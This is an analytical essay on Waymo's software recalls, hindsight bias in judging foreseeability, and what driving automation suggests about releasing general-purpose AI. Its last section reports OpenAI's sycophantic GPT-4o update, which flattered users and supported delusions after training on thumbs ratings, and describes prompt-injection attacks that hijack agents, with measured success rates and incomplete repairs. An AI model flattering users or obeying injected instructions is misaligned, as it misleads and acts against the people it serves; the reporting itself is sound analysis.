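In the United States, drivers generally have to wait for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for such a bus but drove on too early.

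The cause was an interaction between a long-standing feature for keeping Waymo's cars out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses, and a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do, released in August 2025. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new software could classify a waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car out of the way. The older software had the yielding feature but had not shown this behaviour.

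In an invented example, the yielding feature moves the car whenever the predicted chance that a priority vehicle is about to pull out exceeds 20 per cent. The old prediction method gives a loading school bus a 5 per cent chance. The new one is better at predicting when public buses will leave their stops, but it gives the school bus 30 per cent. The new method may be more accurate on average, and the yielding feature still works as designed, but together they send the car past a bus that is still loading children.

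Engineers would not find this error by testing each part separately. They could also miss it when testing the whole car if they ended the test once the car had stopped. To catch it, they would have to rerun old scenarios with every release and continue each one until the bus folded its stop arm. Cruise's 2023 collision with an articulated bus also involved code that was only weeks old.

In Waymo's first known event, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company updated the whole fleet between November 5 and 17, outside its normal release schedule, and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

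### School buses after the repair

Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistance agent the query "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. The query was reasonable, but the car acted on a wrong answer, so this failure had a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports a further case on March 25.

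On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26-006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo completed the repair on November 17, 2025 (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Safety engineer Phil Koopman had already concluded that the recall had not fully solved the problem (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

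Most of the incidents came after the repair, but the repair may still have made them much less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, while nearly twelve months passed between the repair and the query. For example, if there had been ten incidents a month before the repair and two a month after it, the totals would have been about 20 before and 23 after, despite an 80 per cent fall in the monthly rate.

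NHTSA keeps the actual totals for Waymo school bus incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The public counts measure different things. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, but NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin. Waymo's count of 12 included only the citations it had linked to the August release, the last of them on November 14, 2025.

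Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a school bus without being cited, as happened in the first known event, in September 2025.

### Floodwater

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

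The same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The permanent remedy was still in development, according to the May 6 filing, and NHTSA told the company to describe it in an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has since finished the remedy.

Floods were also on Koopman and Fratrik's 2019 list. Waymo had identified the condition too, since its software could detect dangerous water and the company described its new restrictions as "additional". Waymo therefore already had precautions, but they were inadequate. More sensors would have done little to help this car because it had already detected the water.

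### Perception, prediction and priority

The recall filings describe failures at several stages between the sensors and the brakes.

| Event | What the car recognised | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Did not recognise the closure signs | Perception |
| Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | Possibly not the construction zone | Perception, priority or both |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The bus, since it stopped or slowed | Prediction, which led to a wrong priority |
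| Austin school bus, January 2026 | A possible school bus, but not whether its signals were active | A remote agent's answer |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Water that might be too deep | Choice of response |
| Officer directing traffic | The officer's directions, until something hid the officer | Probably memory of the directions |

A developer who treats all of these as detection problems will repair the wrong part in several cases. The entry for the officer is the least certain because Waymo's public account is brief. The officer case resembles the loss of tracking history in Uber's Tempe crash.

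### Why a repair can miss the next case

Waymo's school bus update stopped the software from prioritising clearing the way over waiting. This fixed one cause that engineers had traced, but a car can still pass a stopped bus illegally for other reasons, such as a remote agent's mistake. Cars can also approach the bus from different directions. In the Atlanta incident that prompted the first federal investigation, the car came out of a side street and passed in front of the bus, according to NHTSA.

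The June repair for closed lanes had a similar gap. It improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". The traffic break on Interstate 280 was different because police were controlling traffic on a freeway. If the software did not detect a possible construction zone there, the June improvement would not have applied.

Testing can hide these gaps. If engineers replay the 13 spring entries with the new software and it avoids all 13, that is weak evidence that it will avoid other closures, because they designed the repair around those cases. A final test on closures the team has never studied, with different signs, cone spacing and lighting, would be more informative. Waymo did not describe its tests in its account of the June remedy.

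The November entries may have had the same cause as those in May or a new one. Wilkins quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both recognition and response. A recall filing worded this way does not show whether the June changes failed or did not apply to the autumn closures.

Chains and gates followed a similar course, since Waymo's cars hit more of them after its 2024 update.

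### Repairing software or restricting the cars

A restriction takes effect sooner than a software repair. Waymo limited its cars' exposure to floods on the day of the incident. After the May 18 entries, Waymo took 29 days to begin installing new software and 42 days to finish. The school bus repair took 56 days from the first known event. The company also does not have to understand the cause of a weakness before imposing a restriction, because a driverless car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane.

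Restrictions also have gaps. Weather controls may keep a car off a flooded road after heavy rain, but they will not help if a water main bursts on a dry day. The car might then slow without stopping, as it did in April. UL 4600 addresses this problem by including unforecast snow among the conditions developers should consider. A freeway ban also moves trips onto city streets, where cars encounter more pedestrians and junctions.

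A restriction can be much narrower than a ban, such as blocking a single stretch of road. Of the 24 entries into closed lanes, 18 happened on four dates: April 19, May 18, November 5 and November 9. Cars with the same software may have encountered the same closure one after another. If each date involved only one closure, and Waymo had blocked that stretch for the whole fleet as soon as the first car entered, it could have prevented up to 14 of the 18 entries. Waymo would have had to learn of the first entry within minutes, which is difficult if the car does not detect that it has entered a closed lane.

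For school buses, Waymo relied on the software repair, though it could also have restricted service when children travel to and from school. That restriction would have been inconvenient because buses stop on many residential streets, but it would also have protected against the remote agent's mistake.

The strongest safeguard is to restrict the cars first and lift the restriction only when there is good evidence that the repair works. Waymo restricted its cars in May but resumed freeway service nine days after it began installing the new software, which left little time to learn how the software handled closures on real roads. In California, the company now has to satisfy the DMV before it can resume.

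### Waymo's account

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events, which it attributed to unusual circumstances. It called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". According to Potter, the company described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and cited 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. "Isolated" poorly describes 11 entries in 40 days, after a recall for the same behaviour, though the events may well be rare per mile. The crash figure covers all driving and does not measure the cars' performance in construction zones.

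Waymo also compared its cars with human drivers when it decided on the school bus recall. Human drivers do pass stopped buses, and in the January incident in Austin, the NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the same bus, including the Waymo car. The comparison would be useful if Waymo published how often its cars and human drivers each pass stopped buses, but in its filing Waymo says only that its safety board reviewed information on human drivers.

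The company's best argument is that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability probably does reduce the danger, and the same argument applies to workers in a closed lane. But even a car that reacts instantly needs about 5 metres to stop from 20 mph under hard braking, and a child can step out from in front of a bus less than that distance ahead of the car. In one of the violations that Austin's school district documented, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

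## Hindsight bias and base rates in judging foreseeability

Anyone who asks today whether Waymo should have foreseen its cars entering closed freeway lanes already knows that the cars entered them. That knowledge can make the event seem more predictable than it was. It also makes warnings easy to find, because someone who knows how a crash happened can search decades of manuals, standards and research for the few lines that describe it. A developer could fairly object that almost any crash would look foreseeable if judged this way.

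### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on hindsight bias. In the first, students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account, while others also read that one of the four outcomes had happened, which was false for most of them.

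In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher average probability if they had read that it happened, with an average increase of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, the probability of a British victory rose from 34 to 57 per cent.

In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, but they still rated it 9.2 points more likely than people who did not know it. In the third, people who knew the outcome guessed what uninformed students had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. Someone who calls a crash foreseeable after it has happened is making a similar guess about what an engineer could have expected beforehand.

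Outcomes also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the account was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. People who read that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those who read that the Gurkhas had won. A line in an owner's manual may similarly seem more important after a crash. Before the Williston crash, Tesla's warning about road types was one of 16 warnings in the manual's driver-assistance section.

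Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge in winter, in case debris caught under it and caused a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million. The students had to apply a rule that American courts use for negligence, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The operator was therefore worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10 per cent.

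Twenty-four per cent of the students who heard the evidence as a planning hearing chose to hire the operator, while 57 per cent of those who heard it as a trial after a flood held the city liable for not hiring one. A judge told some of the trial group to consider how events could have turned out differently, but this made almost no difference. The students decided alone rather than as a jury and had no instructions on the burden of proof. A trial may also invite people to assign blame in a way that a hearing does not.

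Professional judges show the bias too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment with 84 German judges. Those who knew the outcome rated the specific harm that occurred as more foreseeable, and found negligence more often, than those who did not. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether some harm was foreseeable in general, although they may have understood that question differently. The jury in the Benavides case faced the same difficulty, because it judged a 2019 design knowing that a woman had died.

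Hindsight bias is modest on average. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a similar effect, an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means that a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than do about 65 per cent of people who don't know it. Studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects, though *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reports more promising results from an instruction to jurors.

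Replications of the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found a pooled effect of only 0.12. The two failures have very similar designs and may share data. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen ran ten experiments with 2,043 people and found that harmful outcomes raised both the perceived probability of harm and judgements of negligence. The bias is probably real, but not large enough to make every judgement of foreseeability worthless.

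Considering the outcome can be reasonable, because an accident is evidence about the risk that existed before it. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a system fails once per million miles or once per 10 million. If it fails within its first million miles, they should raise the probability of the higher rate from 50 to about 87 per cent. *Hindsight Evidence* criticises courts for not considering outcomes systematically in this way. According to *Finding Error*, an accident can also be evidence of what a defendant believed, if the defendant was in a position to know the risk and now has reason not to be fully candid. A developer with unpublished test logs may be such a defendant. But the accident does not show which conditions the developer had listed, so a dated record is still necessary.

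### Why a match with a list proves little

Suppose a list contains ten conditions, such as rain, glare and roadworks, and each is present on 20 per cent of ordinary trips, independently of the others. About 11 per cent of those trips (0.8^10) would have none of the conditions, so about 89 per cent would match at least one. Even if every crash matched the list, matches would be only 1.12 times as common among crashes as among ordinary trips.

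If a document lists 50 independent conditions, each present on 5 per cent of trips, 92 per cent of trips will match at least one. Real conditions tend to occur together, which lowers that share, but longer lists raise it. A document that names enough conditions will therefore seem to have predicted nearly every crash.

A single condition can be informative if someone also counts the trips that ended safely. Suppose glare is present on 20 per cent of trips and in 60 per cent of crashes. A trip with glare is six times as likely to end in a crash as one without. If glare were present on 60 per cent of trips, the same crash figure would show no added risk.

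Recorded data can be stronger evidence than a match with a known triggering condition, because they may show how the condition caused the crash. In Tempe, investigators could follow each change in how Uber's software classified Elaine Herzberg and see how it affected the software's predictions. That evidence doesn't depend on how many other trips included a jaywalker.

### Why silence after a repair proves little

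Suppose a failure occurs once per 5 million miles on average, and the company installs a repair that does nothing. It should expect two failures in the next 10 million miles, but the chance of none is still e^−2, or about 14 per cent. If the repair halves the failure rate, the chance of none is 37 per cent. Ten million miles without a failure are therefore weak evidence that the repair worked, and even weaker evidence that it worked completely.

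The rule of three puts the failure rate below 3/n per mile, with 95 per cent confidence, if no failures occur in n miles. The 3 comes from solving e^(−rn) = 0.05, where r is the failure rate that would give only a 5 per cent chance of no failures in n miles, so rn is almost exactly 3. After 10 million miles without a failure, the upper bound is one failure per 3.3 million miles, which is higher than the rate before the repair. The company would need 15 million failure-free miles to rule out the old rate and 150 million to show that the repair had cut it by 90 per cent.

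Miles driven after a repair count as evidence that it works only if the vehicle could have met the condition during them. Driving in August, when few school buses run, does little to test a repair for school buses, and driving in a dry month does little to test one for floods. The company also has to notice every failure.

A failure after a repair can make an effective repair look ineffective. A repair that cuts the failure rate in this example by 90 per cent still leaves an 18 per cent chance of at least one failure in 10 million miles. Several failures in a short period, like Waymo's 11 entries into closed lanes in 40 days, are much harder to explain as bad luck.

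### Which exposure figures exist

Companies rarely publish how often their cars encounter a particular condition. Most operators of driverless cars also publish little or nothing about their total mileage, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, could compare only Waymo with human drivers. Waymo publishes its miles by small areas of each city, but these figures don't show how many chains, school buses or closed lanes its cars passed safely.

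NHTSA's incident reporting order has also changed. It at first covered any physical contact with a driverless car, but from June 16, 2025, it used thresholds closer to those for police reports. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22 per cent of the earlier incidents they studied were serious enough that a reasonable person might have reported them to the police. A fall in reports after June 2025 could therefore reflect the new rule rather than safer driving.

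Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found other problems in the same records. Removing duplicates and reports outside the study's scope reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 incidents. Searching for driverless crashes by selecting reports with the driver type "None" yields 455 Waymo incidents and one other for 2021 to 2024, because Cruise listed the driver type as a remote operator instead.

A tow is also a poor sign of a serious crash, because companies tow cars that cannot resume driving by themselves, whatever the damage. In 791 crashes, only the automated car needed a tow, while the other vehicle needed one in 159.

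Manufacturers also differ in how many crashes they detect, which is partly why NHTSA did not rely on report counts alone in its Autopilot investigation.

Researchers sometimes have to combine incident and mileage figures that cover different places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million automated miles, but notes that the incidents came from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety considers federal monitoring inadequate for a large expansion of automated vehicles.

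### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
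| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's crash counts come from its reports to NHTSA and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent, so the result does not depend on it.

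Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) instead read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Smart Cities Dive reports that they found 1.28 such crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81 per cent, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

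Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo acknowledges several gaps. It does not yet have enough miles for a separate result on fatal crashes. Its figures mostly combine all versions of its software, so a good average could hide a bad release. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a crash rate below the benchmark does not prove that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

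Empty cars also affect the injury figures, because they have no occupants to injure. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of more serious crashes that injured someone. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deployed, which do not depend on having passengers, fell by a similar amount.

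Automated cars can have a much lower overall crash rate than human drivers and still fail repeatedly under one condition. Over 100 million miles at the rates in the table, human drivers would have 377 injury crashes and Waymo's cars 67. Suppose 10 of the 67 happened under a condition that accounted for two of the human crashes. Waymo's cars would have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes overall, but five times as many under that condition.

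Waymo's comparison also leaves out most of the company's known recurring failures. It excludes freeways, where the cars entered closed lanes, and a crash count misses cars that pass a school bus without hitting anyone. The 16 collisions with chains and gates that led to Waymo's recall injured nobody. Teoh and colleagues excluded incidents in car parks and did not count a parking gate arm hitting a car as a crash. The low crash rates are strong evidence about injuries on city streets, but little evidence about how Waymo's cars handle these conditions.

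### A fairer test of foreseeability

A fair test has to limit the choices that a critic can make after the crash:

1. Fix the description of the condition before searching for warnings, if possible by taking the wording from a document older than the crash.
2. Require a dated record from before the crash that names the condition in that much detail.
3. Count the other conditions in the same record that caused no crash, and the times that cars met the named condition safely.
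4. Estimate what a feasible precaution would have cost and prevented, using only what the developer could have known.

Scientists use a similar safeguard when they preregister a study by recording their predictions before they see the results. Preregistration may not remove hindsight bias. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* quotes researchers who write that the need for this protection "has been taken for granted". Fixing the description in advance can still stop a critic from broadening or narrowing it until it matches a warning.

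The Ford case is strong on the first two parts. The description can come from the 2002 cruise control standard, which named stationary targets specifically rather than in a long list of hazards. Ford had even more precise notice, because before it sold the cars it had set their cruise control to ignore some stopped vehicles when traveling above 65 mph.

The third part is the weakest. Nobody has published how many stopped vehicles Ford's cars passed safely in hands-free mode. NHTSA also looked specifically for crashes into stopped or slow vehicles and other stationary objects, so its count does not measure how dangerous the condition was.

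The cost of a precaution depends on which one Ford chose to consider. Suppose each of the 129,000 cars that NHTSA is investigating drives 2,000 hands-free miles a year at 75 mph. Capping hands-free mode at 65 mph would add about four hours a year to each driver's travel time. If that time is worth $20 an hour, the delay would cost about $10.6 million a year across all the cars. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the cap would have to prevent about one death a year to justify the delay. Drivers could avoid the delay by steering themselves, but Ford could still argue that the benefit was uncertain before the crashes.

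Ford has less of an argument against precautions with smaller drawbacks. Adding a sentence about the 65 mph limit to the manual would have cost almost nothing, although few drivers might have read it. Requiring drivers to look at the road for longer than 0.2 seconds to restart the attention timer would have caused some extra alerts.

Waymo's collisions with a pickup being towed backwards in Phoenix make a much weaker case for foreseeability, because there is no known earlier record of that condition. A broader description, such as "an unusual vehicle", would match many earlier warnings, but Waymo's cars had probably passed thousands of unusual vehicles safely. Both cars hit the same pickup, so the two collisions also count as only one encounter when estimating how common the condition was.

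Waymo could have kept its cars away from every tow truck, but this would have disrupted the service to avoid a hazard that nobody had recorded. It could also have made its cars slow down for any object that was not moving in the direction it faced. This would have been less disruptive, although errors in the estimated direction would have caused some needless braking. Without an earlier incident or test, Waymo had little basis for estimating how many collisions either precaution would prevent.

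By the time the second car approached the pickup, several minutes after the first collision, the first car's data probably contained a dated record of the exact condition, but it is unclear whether anyone at Waymo had seen it.

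## What the driving record suggests about releasing general-purpose AI

Some critics see driving automation as a warning about general-purpose AI, meaning models like the one behind ChatGPT that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argued in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, July 2023) that both technologies rely on statistical guesses, whether about the next word or the next steering input.

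Cummings drew five lessons from self-driving cars. Automation moves human error from driving to coding, and the resulting failures are hard to predict. Probability estimates cannot replace judgement when information is missing. Models need regular maintenance because the world changes, and their failures can spread, as when stalled robotaxis block fire engines. In her slides, *Deploying AI*, Cummings applied these lessons to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker". She opposed a ban or a pause, but wanted regulators to set operating boundaries and issue permits. In *Autonomous Vehicles Are Driving Blind* (2023), the journalist Julia Angwin complained that distant disaster scenarios were distracting regulators from harm already happening.

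Cummings's claim that driving software and general-purpose AI share statistical methods is the weaker part of her argument, because driving software also has maps, radar and a planner built for one task. Her lesson about unpredictable failures only partly fits the crashes, since someone had already identified many of the triggering conditions. The comparison is more useful for examining how developers respond to known weaknesses.

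### System cards as manuals

Developers often publish a system card when they release a model, describing the tests they ran and the weaknesses they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers the model's behaviour as an agent that runs commands or operates a computer for the user. Without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested.

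In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It left training changes to later models.

The disclosures in system cards, like specific warnings in an owner's manual, show what the developer knew at release. They can be more informative than the carmakers' warnings because they often include measured failure rates, which those warnings lacked. But few users are likely to read them. The Fable 5 card is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

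### Users who approve an agent's actions

Agent developers also rely on users to catch mistakes. In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. It included a "Watch Mode" to keep users aware of what the agent was doing on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advised users to check carefully when the agent asked them to confirm a purchase or an email.

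Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind of supervision in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In the study, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

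This result is the best evidence that a lesson from driving applies to general-purpose AI. Unlike NHTSA in its Autopilot investigation, Anthropic knew how many dangerous cases the testers had faced, so it could calculate the share they caught. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than someone with files to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check that lets the agent work longer without interruption.

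That automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands and missed 116. The testers had rejected only six of those 116, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. People might review more carefully if they saw fewer requests, but the study did not test this.

### Limits with and without enforcement

Claude Code has an option that turns off all permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "unsafe in most situations", yet a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Tesla similarly told drivers to use Autosteer only on certain highways but did not enforce the instruction. But Claude Code users get a clearer warning than Tesla's drivers did, because the option's name includes the word "dangerously". Some may also run the agent in an isolated environment where it can do little damage.

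Anthropic enforces other limits, such as its ban on using Claude to develop competing models. The ban was already in its terms of service when the June *System Card* announced software safeguards against such requests. Anthropic first planned for the safeguards to work without telling the user, but reversed that within 48 hours after a strong public reaction, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a limit closer to General Motors' restriction to mapped highways. All users get a version with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for the less restricted one.

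### Competition over release dates

There is less evidence that competition over release dates leads AI companies to accept known weaknesses. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows that the company wanted to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly", so it set its safeguards strictly enough that they blocked some harmless requests. The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Uber had made the opposite choice when it delayed braking to avoid false alarms.

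Anthropic did not mention a competitor's schedule. AI companies may face the same incentives as robotaxi companies, but the claim that these incentives lead them to release unsafe models is based mostly on analogy.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model praised virtually any idea and supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that it had also fuelled users' anger and urged impulsive actions.

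OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 10 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 4 and 9. The honest answer wins on the main signal alone, but the flattering one wins 15 to 14 when the scores are added. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal.

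Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experienced staff to try the model and gave it to a small number of users. The automated results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. But OpenAI judged their reaction partly by thumbs ratings, a kind of feedback it had also used in training, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on that test.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It released the update because users had responded positively, and later said this decision was "the wrong call".

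By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The testers' remark seems more significant now than it would have at the time, and OpenAI did not publish how often testers had felt the same about earlier updates that caused no trouble. OpenAI's own records are stronger evidence that it had prior notice. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI knew about the general risk but missed the problem in this update, much as Waymo missed how its new prediction software would behave around school buses.

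Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that OpenAI released the update too soon. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a release, even if users seemed to like the model.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against the user's wishes. Security researchers demonstrated such attacks on OpenAI's Atlas soon after its launch, according to Fortune (2025). In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. It kept the agent available while strengthening its defences, so prompt injection is an accepted condition.

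Developers now publish measurements of it. The February figures below come from VentureBeat, and The Decoder reported the result for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic commissioned the test that compared its models with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The October figure follows from the robustness score of 97.13 per cent in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

| 2026 | System | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
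|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | General test, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol with automated review | Commissioned test | 5.83% |
| July | Three Claude models with automated review | Commissioned test | 0% |
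| October | GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own test | About 2.9% |

The tests differ too much to rank the models by these numbers. But Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate of 5.5 per cent on the same general test, so Opus 5 was a clear improvement.

The test's result of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. By the rule of three, no successes in 720 independent attempts would put the true rate below about 0.4 per cent. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If repeated runs of a scenario nearly always have the same result, the bound is closer to 4 per cent. Even this higher bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) reports that an outside researcher later succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of attempts on a small sample. In November, *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor,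 recorded successful attacks on leading models from every provider, although the company has an interest in showing that the danger persists.

Repairs to general-purpose AI can fail for the same reason as repairs to automated cars. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times, just as 13 closed-lane incidents may represent only a few different closures.

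Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks on its automated check and kept another set for a final test. After Anthropic repaired the check, it caught about half of the hidden attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. The repair therefore helped against attacks Anthropic had not studied, but it was incomplete.

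### Where the comparison breaks down

A low average failure rate is less reassuring for prompt injection than for a hazard that occurs by chance, such as a truck crossing a car's path, because an attacker can keep changing a message until an agent obeys it. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts will succeed about 100 times if it reaches agents 100,000 times.

General-purpose models also have no clear design domain. A company can keep a robotaxi off freeways, but the same AI model may help one person with a spreadsheet and another with a personal crisis. OpenAI wrote that a year before the sycophantic update, it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Cummings's proposal for operating boundaries is therefore harder to apply to a whole model, although a regulator could set boundaries for particular uses, such as access to bank accounts.

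Harm from general-purpose AI is also harder to count than harm from driving crashes. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collected 547 confirmed failures of programming agents from public reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The most serious failures happened during ordinary tasks, not deliberate misuse. But the total number of tasks is unknown, so these reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Harm from sycophancy is even harder to measure, because a person who makes a bad decision after a flattering answer may never connect the two.

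Developers can withdraw some models much faster than carmakers can repair cars. OpenAI restored its old model within about five days of starting the release, whereas Waymo's school bus repair took 56 days. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, following a US export-control directive. Developers can't do either with a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. A quick withdrawal also can't undo a payment or recover a leaked file.

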